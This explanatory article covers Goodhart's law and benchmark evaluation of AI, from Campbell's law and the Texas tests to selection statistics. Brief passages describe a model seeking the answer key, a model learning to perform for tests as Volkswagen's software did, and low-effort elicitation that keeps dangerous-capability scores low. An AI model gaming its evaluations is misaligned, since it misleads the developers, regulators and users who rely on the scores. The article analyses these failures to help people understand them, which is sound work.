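# Goodhart's law in AI evaluation: when benchmark scores stop tracking the real goal

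## What Goodhart's law says, and what benchmarks and evaluations are

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or systems aim at the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated the idea in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. In artificial intelligence (AI), the measures are mostly test scores. Developers, customers and governments want to know whether an AI system is capable, useful or safe. They cannot observe those qualities directly, so they use the system's test scores as a measure.

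In every field where Goodhart's law comes up, people use a score they can observe to make a decision that depends on a goal they cannot observe. Suppose the managers of a hospital are choosing software to read X-rays. They care about how well each program will work for future patients, but they only know what share of some old X-rays it read correctly. That share is a proxy, a measure that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. The difference between the score and the true value of the goal is called the discrepancy.

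A proxy that doesn't perfectly match the goal can still be very useful, and often there is no alternative. Problems start when somebody applies optimisation pressure to the score, which means training a system to raise it, making design choices that raise it, or just picking the top scorer out of many candidates.

### From money to exams

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, called the experience of running it troublesome. The Bank of England had equations that predicted how much money people and companies would hold, and *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank paper, compared those predictions with actual holdings up to early 1974. The equations worked in most quarters for a narrow definition of money, but holdings under a broad definition,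 M3, grew persistently faster than predicted. The Bank attributed this to the 1971 arrangements changing how the deposit banks behaved.

Goodhart made the general claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He probably did not mean it as a theory. A first-person encyclopedia entry, apparently his own and reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the sentence as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

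In 1976, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a broader statement, now known as Campbell's law. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law arguably has priority over Goodhart's.

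Goodhart's claim is that a statistical link breaks down, so a number that used to be informative no longer is. Campbell agreed, and added that the underlying activity gets worse. One of his examples shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the number misleading. Campbell also reported, from the work of Jerome Skolnick, that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that burglars were confessing to some they had not committed, and false confessions harm justice itself. If only the measure were damaged, as in Goodhart's claim, people could discard it and look for another.

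The best-known wording came later than either. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), where Hoskin wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". These versions are easier to remember, but they omit Goodhart's "tend to". Read literally, they imply that a target carries no information. Evidence from schools suggests that this is too strong.

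### The Texas tests

From 1994, Texas gave pupils in most grades a yearly test of reading and mathematics, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were appraised and, in some cases, paid. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) compared those gains with Texas pupils' gains on a second test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

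NAEP works as a check because it covers much the same skills without the pressure to raise scores. No teacher's pay depended on it. Trained consultants gave the test instead of the class teacher, and each pupil answered only a sample of a large pool of questions. There were no results for individual schools, so a school had nothing to gain by drilling for it. But Texas published the TAAS questions after every round, and the next year's questions looked a lot like them. If fourth graders had become much better readers, they should have done better on both tests.

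Fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on both tests between 1994 and 1998, but by very different amounts. Klein and his co-authors measured the gains in standard deviations, meaning the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores among pupils. For scale, much smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading by about 0.25. On NAEP, the national test, Texas scores rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS, the state test, they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. So if NAEP is accurate, at least half of the gain on TAAS did not reflect better reading.

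The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black pupils. On NAEP the gap was large and grew slightly, while on TAAS it shrank and by 1998 was about half the size of the NAEP gap. An official who relied on TAAS would have concluded that Texas was closing the gap, even though NAEP scores showed no narrowing.

The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual pupils, TAAS maths scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on a different maths test, which is lower than usual but respectable. For school averages, the correlation was only 0.02, while the other tests had correlations with one another of 0.71 to 0.88. Schools were under pressure to raise their TAAS averages, and those averages no longer matched results on the other tests. This fits Goodhart's law closely, but Klein and colleagues were reluctant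 to draw conclusions from 20 schools in one part of the state.

The divergence also doesn't prove that the national test is right, because a state test and a national test can differ in content. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this should affect the earlier and later years about equally and so have little effect on the gains. The study did not establish the cause, but it suggested a plausible one, citing teachers who reported that schools were spending a great deal of class time on narrow practice for TAAS. If so, Campbell's point about measures distorting the process they monitor applies too, because those hours came out of other lessons.

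But some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade maths, Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the country, though its TAAS gains over a slightly later period were larger. An earlier study from RAND, the research organisation where Klein's team also worked, had praised the state's NAEP results. The two studies are mostly compatible, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presented them as being in direct conflict. An accountability system can improve teaching and inflate scores on its own test at the same time, and the one in Texas may well have done both.

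### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can stop working. In their set-up, a decision-maker can see a metric, *M*, but not the goal, *G*, and so accepts anything whose *M* is above some threshold.

The simplest case, regressional Goodhart, requires only noise. Let *M* = *G* + error, where the error is random. Something with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but probably also a lucky error, so its *G* will usually be lower than its *M* suggests. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the top scorer has partly selected for luck on those particular questions. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, says it seems the easiest of the four types to beat. I think both are right, because the noise is always there, but someone who knows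 its rough size can discount the score. How much to discount depends on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the effect weak for normally distributed errors and possibly severe when extreme errors are common.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range and stops tracking it when optimisation pushes beyond that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. Data from normal days would not reveal the fault. In AI, a reward model (a program trained to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers) may score ordinary answers much as people would, but give top marks to bizarre answers of a kind that nobody rated.

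Causal Goodhart arises when the decision-maker intervenes, rather than only selecting as in the previous two cases. If two things are correlated because a third causes both, raising one directly does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and a chatbot trained against it produces longer answers that are no better. Causal Goodhart can occur even when the decision-maker has misunderstood nothing, because intervening can change the system itself, as building enough windmills in a windy place will change the wind.

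The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them, which the officials had not considered. If Klein and his co-authors are right about test practice, the Texas schools did something similar but much more innocent when they raised pupils' familiarity with one style of question, which had not mattered much before. In AI, the second party is a company that trains its model on close copies of the questions its customers will look at, or a model that looks for the answer key itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this variant because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

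The variants often occur together, and all four can contribute to one high score. Separating them is still useful because they have different remedies. Testing on new questions will expose a model that scored well by luck, but it won't help with a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers, since it will do the same on the new questions.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Its builders start from a construct, the quality they want to measure, such as reasoning or coding ability. Then they collect tasks, such as exam questions, puzzles that specialists write for the benchmark, or real bugs from software projects. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether each answer passes.

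The grader for a multiple-choice question can be a few lines of code that compare two letters. For a programming task, it is usually a set of automatic tests that run the model's code and check whether it behaves correctly. Essays and medical advice need a human judge or another AI model with a marking guide. Code-based graders are cheap and consistent, but they only suit tasks with checkable answers, so benchmarks tend to favour those tasks whether or not they're the ones people care about.

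The builders or the testers must also decide what instructions the model gets, which tools it may use, how much time or computing it may use, and how many attempts it gets. These choices can affect the score as much as the model does. For example, a model that solves a certain type of problem 30% of the time has an expected score of 30% if it gets one attempt at each problem. If it gets five independent attempts and any success counts, its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A percentage therefore means very little without the test conditions.

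The final score is usually an average over a limited number of tasks, so it varies by chance depending on which tasks are included. A model that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way if the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters. They rarely are, which is part of the larger question of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality the test is named after.

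A typical public benchmark is badly protected compared with TAAS. Texas at least wrote new questions every year, while many benchmarks keep the same questions for years, often on a public website along with the answers. Developers also run these tests on their own models and publish the results themselves.

### Evaluations, and who relies on them

An evaluation, or eval, is any organised test of an AI system. Benchmarks are one kind. Others have no fixed list of questions. For example, a team of experts might spend two weeks trying to get a model to misbehave.

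A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. Testers give the system good tools and clear instructions and try to get its best work. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure is less conclusive because a better prompt or a larger budget might have changed the result.

A safety evaluation tests whether a system could cause harm, or whether it would. Some safety evaluations are capability tests, such as whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Others test behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, deceives its users, or ignores an instruction to stop. A good result on a behavioural test shows that the model did not behave harmfully during the test, but people want to use it to claim that the model will not do so afterwards, with millions of users.

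Developers use these results the most. They use scores during training to decide which version of a model to keep, and afterwards to advertise it, so they influence the scores as well as rely on them. Buyers mostly just consult the scores, as when a firm choosing a model for its customer service desk looks at published results because testing six models on its own work is expensive. Any gap that developers' efforts have created between scores and ability can then distort the firm's choice. Forecasters extend the trend in scores to guess when AI will be able to do some job, and their forecasts go wrong if scores have been rising faster than ability.

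Regulators and safety teams inside AI companies use evaluation results to check whether a model has passed a threshold of dangerous capability, above which it needs stronger safeguards or stays unreleased. Developers want high scores on coding benchmarks, but they can benefit from low scores on these tests because a high score means delay and expense. A half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities is enough to produce a low score.

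## How a measurable score takes over when the goal cannot be observed

Most people who use a score know that it is only a stand-in for what they care about, but they may still end up basing their decisions on it. Sometimes they forget the difference, or their pay depends on the score even though they see the difference clearly. And sometimes they work in a field where nobody will fund or publish a project without a good score, so their private opinion of it hardly matters.

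### Surrogation

Surrogation is treating a measure as the thing it measures. A manager responsible for customer satisfaction is surrogating if they come to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the habit and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. People surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a company's strategic goal than when it depended on several measures of the same goal.

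Participants still favoured the measure when the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when favouring it meant giving up some pay. This suggests that they were confused and didn't just want the money.

Choi and colleagues tested an explanation from psychology, which is that people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. This can happen only when the real quantity is hard to assess, the substitute is easy to assess, and the person fails to reject the substitute. For example, someone asked whether a model is good at reasoning may instead answer with its score on a reasoning benchmark, which takes seconds to look up. Using several measures probably helps because it makes people more likely to reject the substitute. According to an article on surrogation in business, reprinted by the NZ Herald, multiple metrics make it obvious that no single one captures the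 whole strategy.

Self-interest makes a later experiment much harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways to cut costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but could harm it. Half received a fixed payment, and the other half received 20% of whatever the plant saved. On the nine-option scale, where higher means more surrogation, the fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the bonus group 6.98. But someone who fully understood the value of clean water could have made the same choice for the money, so the result is better evidence that bonuses motivate people than that they make people confuse savings with the plant's real goal.

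People may surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the goal, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate. If that holds generally, a chart of benchmark scores on the office wall could cause surrogation at an AI company that never ties bonuses to them. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, suggests why. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategies. More mental effort was associated with less surrogation.

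Choi, Hecht and Tayler also found, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), that people who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, discussing the strategy without choosing it did not have the same effect. This is a little discouraging for AI, where most people who use a benchmark had no part in deciding what it should measure.

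Numbers can also distort a choice when nobody has mistaken the measure for the goal. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people had to trade one quality off against another. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheap hotel with a lower one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The expensive hotel was chosen by 51.6% of those who saw numerical ratings and 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices.

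The participants' stated priorities don't seem to explain this. In a similar choice between restaurants, Chang and colleagues asked people whether the cost or the journey mattered more. About three quarters picked cost, whichever of the two had appeared as a number. Showing an attribute as a number did make it easier to compare, since anyone can see how much bigger one number is than another. People who felt less comfortable with numbers were less prone to the effect, so the engineers who choose AI models are probably more prone to it than most. A firm comparing two models may have a benchmark score for each, plus a colleague's impression that one is easier to work with. These experiments suggest that the firm will give that impression less weight than it thinks the impression deserves.

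All of this evidence comes from people making quick decisions in made-up or simplified situations, none of them inside an AI company. Real cases are hard to interpret. Tayler and Michael Harris blame surrogation for the account fraud scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers let a count of products sold to each customer replace the strategy of building long-term relationships. They may be right, but staff under pressure to hit a sales target have a reason to chase it whether or not they have forgotten its purpose.

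### Paying for the part that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled what such rewards do to people who are not confused. In their model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. A bonus for measured work makes the worker try harder, which is the usual argument for bonuses, but it also pulls effort away from the unmeasured work. Their opening example is a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to drill the basic skills on the test. The Texas tests raised the same worry.

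Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between measured work, *a*, and unmeasured work, *b*, and the true value of the result is √(*a* × *b*). If the worker does none of one kind of work, the result has no value, however much time goes to the other.

| Hours on *a* (the measure) | Hours on *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1 raises the measure from 5 to 9 and cuts the value from 5 to 3. Someone who watches only the measure sees an 80% improvement while the value falls by 40%. At the top of the table, a worker who starts at 2 and 8 has been neglecting the measured work, so moving to 5 and 5 improves both the measure and the value. The same reward can therefore help at first and then do harm, while the measure rises throughout.

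With a bonus, this worker earns money for an extra hour on *a* but nothing for an extra hour on *b*. If the two are equally tiring, a worker who cares only about pay and effort will spend no time on *b*, and the value drops to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the result is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract of the type they study pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. This is because any bonus for the measured work drives the unmeasured work to zero, while under a fixed wage the worker doesn't care how the hours are split, so the employer can ask for 5 hours on each.

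The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. That is plausible for teachers and many researchers, but less so for an AI company, which nobody can put on a fixed wage. Its income depends on customers and investors, many of whom see little except the scores. But those customers eventually find out whether the product works, and some leave if it doesn't, so the company still has a reason to do some unmeasured work. It is more likely to split its effort something like 9 to 1 between measured and unmeasured work than 10 to 0.

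When both kinds of work get some effort, the model gives a formula for the best bonus. Leaving risk aside, it is

bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. At 5 and 5 in the example, *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal and each hour displaces exactly one hour, so the best bonus is zero. But *d* can also be negative. If drilling the basics makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, rewarding the basics helps with both, and the bonus should be larger than *B*₁ alone would justify.

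Much of the disagreement about benchmarks is about *d*. Rewarding a model's score on maths problems is a good idea if the training that raises the score also improves unmeasured kinds of reasoning, but it may not be if that training uses up time and computing that would have gone into making the model reliable. We can't tell from the theory which is true, because *d* has to come from data.

Some evidence suggests that businesses behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains. A franchisee, who runs a branch as an independent business, pays the chain at most 10% of sales and so has a strong reason to sell more. Managers of near-identical branches that the chain owns typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the model, the franchisee also profits from the branch's long-term value and so won't damage it to raise one month's sales, while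 a salaried manager with a sales bonus might. Other theories could also explain this pattern.

The model mostly concerns honest effort spent on the wrong tasks. People can also raise a measure without doing either kind of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her performance rating.

### How shared tests became the way into the field

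AI researchers did not always work under this pressure. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers in language technology recall a time when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research funder, provided "patient money", grants that required no deliverables. A few institutions dominated, and researchers showed their work through toy demonstrations, often of something no machine had done before.

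A demonstration can mislead because the system's builders choose what to show. The engineer John Pierce had charged that the glamour of would-be theories was deceiving the field, regardless of how they performed. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) presents the shared tests of the 1980s as a response to that charge and credits them mainly to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. In their approach, which became known as the Common Task Framework, every team worked on the same concrete problem with the same data and was scored by the same rule. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s in place of the grand claims about general intelligence that had dominated the early field.

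In 1987, on DARPA's first benchmark for turning speech into text, the most advanced AI of the day did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). A funder who relied on experts' opinions of which approach was cleverer would have backed the wrong one, or at least paid too much for it.

Shared tests also changed how people worked daily. *More than Marketing?* (2024), citing the language researcher Kenneth Church, explains that a cheap and well-defined speech evaluation allowed hill climbing, which means making a small change, checking the score, and keeping the change if the score went up. Earlier evaluations had been too infrequent for this. Clear tasks also made it easier for newcomers to join, because a team without connections could prove itself with its score. Hill climbing puts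 direct optimisation pressure on the score, and it was one of the main attractions of shared tests from the start.

Other parts of machine learning followed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and how a DARPA speech programme produced TIMIT, an influential speech recognition benchmark. Using datasets as benchmarks was then central to applied machine learning for decades.

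Funding also came to depend on measurable scores. One of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* dated the change to 2001, when Anthony Tether became DARPA's director. The researcher recalled that the agency used to pay for crazy ideas that just might be a breakthrough, but that under Tether the attitude was "show me the metrics".

Measurable scores have also taken over in academic publishing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews Koch and Peterson's argument that if scientists can win high-status publications only by beating the best existing score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". *Position* (2026) argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine learning research, but that the field often judges work by benchmark numbers instead. Researchers can end up pursuing scores without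 being greedy or mistaking the score for the goal. A student who thinks a benchmark is silly may still need a good score on it to get a paper accepted, and students who refuse to pursue one are less likely to still be in the field ten years later, reviewing other people's papers.

The best reply to these criticisms is that funders who threw out benchmarks would presumably go back to demonstrations and expert judgement, the poor guides that benchmarks were brought in to replace. The history of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, supports both sides. Some of the interviewed researchers regretted that funders had dropped ideas that did not score well immediately, and cited the long decline of neural networks until 2011. Then in 2012 a neural network easily beat other methods at ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson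 says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that neural networks carried so much stigma that it took striking results on a test everyone understood to start changing minds. Without that test, he thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years.

Both accounts could easily be true. Ideas that aren't ready yet do badly on benchmarks, but benchmarks are very good at forcing experts to accept an idea that is ready but unfashionable. Expert judgement also failed here, because experts disliked neural networks for reasons that turned out to be bad. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", which is about right for this period.

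The reply is weaker for some current uses of scores. AI companies launch a new model with a table of its scores, often next to those of its rivals. Since 2023 the largest companies have also published safety frameworks that commit them to thresholds of dangerous capability, and forecasters rely on scores as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* traces a similar change in the sciences, where researchers now use benchmarks to justify claims that the tests were never meant to support. The DARPA speech test was meant only to find out which program made fewer mistakes on the same recordings, and an official awarding grants for speech recognition could use the result almost directly. Test scores are much less direct evidence of whether a model is safe to release.

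### The measurement trap in regulation

Governments are now basing rules on these scores. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that this repeats the old mistake in a worse form. Evaluations belong to the same competitive system as the models, though regulators treat them as an outside check on AI companies. Companies learn what evaluators look for and build their models to meet it. A model can then get better at passing evaluations without getting safer, and regulators cannot easily tell.

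Gasser and colleagues' main comparison is with Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI developer could do the same on purpose, but Gasser and colleagues think the danger goes further because a model could learn to perform for the test without anyone telling it to.

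They also claim that AI removes a step that slows this process elsewhere. A school that wants to game an exam needs teachers who understand the exam and cooperate. With AI, they write, benchmarks feed directly into the reward that training maximises, so no one has to work out how to game them. This is a good point about training, but they overstate it when they write that models adapt during an evaluation and improve immediately. Running a benchmark does not normally change the model. The score affects later versions, because developers train on similar tasks or keep whichever version did best. People are therefore still involved, and a regulator can make it harder for them to game the benchmark by keeping its questions private.

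Regulators want definite thresholds and the public wants clear verdicts, which makes the problem worse by creating constant demand for a single overall score. A model can improve on one quality, such as accuracy, while getting worse on another, such as fairness, and an average hides the decline. Gasser and colleagues want several measures that constrain one another, which fits what Choi, Hecht and Tayler found about pay.

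Checks after release might show whether the tests before release were meaningful, but few such checks exist. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that pre-release evaluation had become sophisticated while monitoring of systems in use remained underdeveloped. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents and to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but it does not say what a regulator should do once companies or models have learned to satisfy the monitoring as well.

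They argue that regulators should expect every measure to decay and should study the decay. They propose regular reviews of whether a metric still tracks what it was meant to, and expiry dates for benchmarks that nobody has revalidated. Calling the decay inevitable goes further than Goodhart's "tend to" and further than the evidence requires, since they acknowledge that some of the rise in benchmark scores reflected real improvements in capability. The speed of decay also matters a great deal, because a test that stays informative for five years may be good enough for regulation, while one that lasts five weeks is not.

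Their preference for procedure over numbers is more debatable. For a platform that optimises user engagement, they would have engineers, independent researchers and affected users meet regularly to discuss who is being harmed and what would count as failure. That could catch problems that no metric covers. But it also means returning to the judgement of a group, and companies can lobby a panel or impress it with a well-chosen demonstration. Speech researchers in the 1980s had reasons for wanting an evaluation that was harder to sway.

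Their last example makes a good case for more measurement. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990 with a main mirror that was the wrong shape by just over two microns, about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated. A panel discussion would probably not have found an error that small. The project lacked an effective independent cross-check, such as a second instrument that did not share the first one's fault.

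## What happens statistically when people select on an imperfect measure

Picking the top scorer leads to errors even when nobody games the measure or confuses it with the goal. To see why, write the measure as a sum:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Here *M* is the score people see, *G* is the true value of the goal, and *ξ* is the discrepancy. Suppose that *G* and *ξ* are independent and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero. Independence means that a good candidate is no more likely than a bad one to score above its true value. *G* has a variance of 1 and *ξ* has a variance of *ε*², so *ε* is the spread of the discrepancy relative to the spread of the goal.

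Someone who sees only *M* can estimate *G* from the straight line that best predicts one from the other. The slope of that line is the covariance of *G* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. The covariance is 1, because *ξ* has nothing to do with *G*, and the variance of *M* is 1 + *ε*², because the variances of independent quantities add up. So the expected goal, given the measure, is

E[*G* | *M*] = *M* / (1 + *ε*²)

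With 100 candidates and *ε* = 0.5, the standard deviation of *M* is √1.25, or about 1.12. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 2.8. Dividing by 1.25 gives an expected goal of about 2.2, and the remaining 0.6 or so is luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value.

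Selection still helped a lot. A candidate picked at random would have an expected goal value of 0, and selecting on a perfect measure would have raised that to 2.5. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected goal | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
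| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |

As the number of candidates grows, the top score becomes more misleading, but the selected candidate keeps getting better. Even a very poor measure helps somewhat. If the discrepancy is twice as spread out as the goal, the top scorer of 100 candidates has an expected score of 5.6 and an expected goal value of 1.1.

The same arithmetic works for a benchmark. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model whose true pass rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and tests each version on its own random set of 500 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The top version will score about 3.8 points above average, of which only 0.9 points will be real. (If all the versions face the same 500 tasks, they share some of their luck, so the error is smaller.)

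### Why the tails matter

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation between the measure *M* and the goal *G* changes as selection gets tighter. They calculate this correlation among only the top fraction *α* of candidates by score.

In the normal case, the correlation falls towards zero, but very slowly. With *ε* = 0.5, it is 0.89 across all candidates, 0.64 within the top 10%, 0.53 within the top 1%, and still 0.35 within the top millionth. It falls because the top scorers all have similar scores, so luck explains more of the differences among them. Selection still works, since the expected goal keeps rising, as in the table.

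Among top scorers, the score tracks the goal even less well when large discrepancies are more common than in a bell curve. In the simplest case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang study, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution. A discrepancy that exceeds a given value then exceeds it by the same amount on average, however high that value is. If the passing score is above 1, every candidate needs a positive discrepancy to reach it, and those who pass overshoot by the same average amount whatever their goal value. The correlation between score and goal among them is therefore exactly zero. When the discrepancy's standard deviation is half the goal's, the average goal value is 0.5 for all candidates and 0.86 for the top 14%, the top 1% and the top millionth.

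Huge discrepancies are rare under a power law, but much less rare than under a bell curve, and the larger the discrepancy a candidate needs to pass, the further it probably overshoots the passing score. Suppose the discrepancy's probability density falls as *x* to the power −3.5 and the passing score is 5. Worthless candidates (*G* = 0) that pass will score 8.3 on average, while perfect ones (*G* = 1) will average only 7.7, so the correlation between score and goal among those that pass is now negative. As the passing score rises further, a candidate's goal value has less effect on whether it passes, because nearly all of its score has to come from the discrepancy. The average goal value of those that pass eventually falls back toward 0.5, the same as picking at random.

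El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful. In the power-law example, the harm is losing what moderate selection had gained. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the measure becomes excellent at the top when the goal's tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, and negatively correlated with the goal when it is lighter.

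The paper also offers a rule of thumb, which is to avoid selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than *ε* = √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation across all candidates. For a correlation of 0.9, *ε* is about 48% (the paper has 49%), so by this rule a university using such an exam shouldn't be much pickier than admitting the top half of its applicants. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

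This rule applies to a bounded goal with a thick-tailed discrepancy. It doesn't apply to the normal case, where a measure with a correlation of 0.89 was very useful for finding the best of 100. It is also far too strict for one of the paper's own examples, where both goal and discrepancy follow power laws. The strong effect appears there only when selection is tighter than about one in four million. The percentages are rough even where the rule applies, because the derivation assumes a small *ε* and gives the evenly spread goal a variance of 1 when it should be 1/12. I take from it only that a high overall correlation does not make tight selection safe.

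### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

So far we have assumed, for simplicity, that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, but often it isn't. For example, a program that passes its tests by a trick has a large discrepancy because it doesn't do the job.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption, which makes little difference with normal distributions. As long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal rises without limit as the passing score rises, even though the correlation among those who pass goes to zero. They call this benign Goodhart, and the table of winners above is an example.

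The share of the winner's lead that is real depends on how measurement error is related to true quality. If *ε* = 0.5 and the two are independent, the share is 80%. It falls to 73% if better candidates also tend to get more flattering scores, with a covariance of 0.2. It rises to 94% with a covariance of −0.2, because good candidates then tend to get scores that understate their quality.

In their second case, the goal is never negative, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, and the worst candidates tend to have the largest discrepancies. Selecting on the measure then drives the expected goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. This meets a stricter definition of strong Goodhart than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, which only requires further selection to do harm. The decline is also faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case suggests. Predicting the effect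 of selection therefore requires knowing how the goal and discrepancy are linked, as well as their tails.

Normally distributed errors can cause trouble too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a measure that is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average but has large normal errors for the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of the goal, so it looks fair. But the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary candidates with large positive errors, rather than to outstanding ones. Kwa and colleagues say that as selection gets stricter, the expected goal ends up at 0, the overall average. It actually ends up at 1, one standard deviation above the average, because the better ordinary candidates need smaller errors to score highly, but they are right that it stops rising.

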